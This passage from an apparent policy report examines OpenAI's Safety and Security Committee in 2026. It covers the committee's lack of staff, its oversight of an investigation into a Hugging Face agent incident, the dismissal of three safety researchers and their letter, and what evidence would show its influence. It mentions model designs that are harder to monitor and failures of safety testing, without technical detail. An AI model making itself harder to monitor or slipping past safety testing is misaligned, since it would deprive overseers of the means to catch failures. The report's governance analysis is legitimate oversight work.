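All the committee's members are part-time directors. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone working for it on oversight of the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and those it has announced work on grants and general operations. It also had no chief executive.

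The Hugging Face investigation shows why directors need their own staff. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A director who spent ten seconds on each would need about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, to look through them. The directors had to rely on someone else to choose what they saw, and without their own staff they would have relied mainly on the company whose failure they were supposed to examine. They did have some independent help from a short investigation published by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

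The company's safety teams were also changing that summer. Its previous head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from new models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if OpenAI is right, the committee had to oversee an unprecedented investigation while some of the people it relied on were leaving.

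OpenAI has said little in reply to the criticism about staffing. Its closest reply is Bret Taylor's testimony that research is the PBC's job, which doesn't address the criticism because few people want the Foundation to run its own laboratory. Campaigners are asking for a handful of analysts who report to the committee, and for published yearly figures on the money, people and computing the committee receives. The 2025 agreement would require OpenAI to lend the committee staff if it reasonably needed them, and OpenAI may have done so without announcing it.

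### The letter from three dismissed researchers

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had all worked on problems that the committee oversees. Korbak was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Balesni worked on tests for misaligned behaviour and on keeping models' reasoning readable.

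A week later, Korbak and colleagues wrote to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council because these groups "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". Financial Express reported that the letter was also addressed to board members, though its salutation names only the three bodies. Korbak and colleagues denied being the source of an article in The Information about model designs that are harder to monitor. They wrote that the leak had damaged their own efforts to get developers to agree on limits for such designs.

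Each also described the conduct in question. Korbak had shared information with outside investigators while OpenAI was still writing the rules for doing so. Balesni had discussed monitoring commitments with people at other companies, and said board members and senior executives knew about this work and supported it. Wang still had the access to an executive's email that she had needed for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove the access, then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

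OpenAI's research leaders answered in a note on 9 October. They alleged breaches of the company's rules on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would go on forgiving mistakes made in good faith. They declined to give details because the company generally keeps employment matters private. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not described the further breach and the researchers say that nobody ever raised some of the rumoured allegations with them.

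The committee is in a better position to find out, since it could ask to see the investigation file and speak to the researchers' former colleagues without managers present. The file matters to the committee's own work because it was overseeing the investigation of an incident, and one of the people dismissed had been the main link between OpenAI and the outside investigators. It is not known whether the committee had any say in the dismissals or answered the letter.

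The researchers recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, stop making its models harder to monitor, and reaffirm that staff could raise concerns openly and work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November, on narrower terms than Altman had promised. It agreed that the whole industry, including OpenAI, should make a commitment on monitoring. It didn't take up the request for clear rules about working with outside organisations, although the researchers blamed the lack of such rules for much of the dispute.

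### Delays without such a committee

AI developers held models back for safety reasons long before any of them had a committee like the SSC. In February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version of its language model GPT-2, because it feared people would use the full version to produce fake news and spam. It released the full model that November. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it, then opened it to customers in March 2023. Google's researchers decided in May 2022 not to release Imagen, which generated images from text, because of the risk of misuse and biases in its training data. Meta kept back a speech generator called Voicebox for similar reasons in June 2023, although Mark Zuckerberg controls its board.

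So managers will sometimes delay a model even when their board has no safety specialists. But most of these decisions cost little revenue, because GPT-2, Imagen and Voicebox were research projects with no paying customers waiting. Anthropic gave up more, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT while Claude was still in the laboratory. A developer's latest model now brings in billions of dollars, so willingness to hold back a research project in 2019 is weak evidence of what managers would do today.

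Governments can also cause delays, as when the Trump administration asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 in June 2026. The SSC had no known role in that case. A late release alone therefore does not show whether OpenAI's managers, the committee or the government was responsible.

Comparing OpenAI with itself before 2024 does not solve this. Its models have become far more dangerous since then, so its managers should be delaying more releases whether or not a committee supervises them.

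### What so few cases can show

Kolter's testimony shows that the committee has used its powers to ask for delays and has got them. The events of 2026 show that having the committee was not enough to prevent a serious failure in testing. We can't tell from either how much the committee reduces risk, because that depends on what OpenAI would have done without it. Two formal requests are too few to measure an effect, especially when nobody outside OpenAI knows which models they concerned.

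The Hugging Face attack does not prove that expert, independent members make no difference. The committee may not have known about the warning signs, and it had one AI safety researcher at the time. Its record with Christiano as a member covers only three months.

A few documents would settle most of this:

- The two formal requests and the minutes around them would identify the models, and show whether OpenAI changed anything during the delay or simply released the same model later.
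- The Safety Advisory Group's and managers' recommendations for each release, set beside the committee's decision, would show whether they ever disagreed. A case in which managers wanted to release a model and the committee refused would be the strongest evidence of its influence.
- Incident reports from May to July 2026, with the dates on which anyone sent them to the committee, would show whether it missed the warnings or never received them.
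- A list of the committee's requests for data, with the answers, would show how much it can find out without staff.

Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to cover much of this in the PBC's annual report on its mission, and to say whether the committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. OpenAI could publish the dates and outcomes without revealing how its models work. The evaluators now inside the company may help too, but METR's study of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run will provide information about the committee only if METR also asks who approved the run and what they knew.
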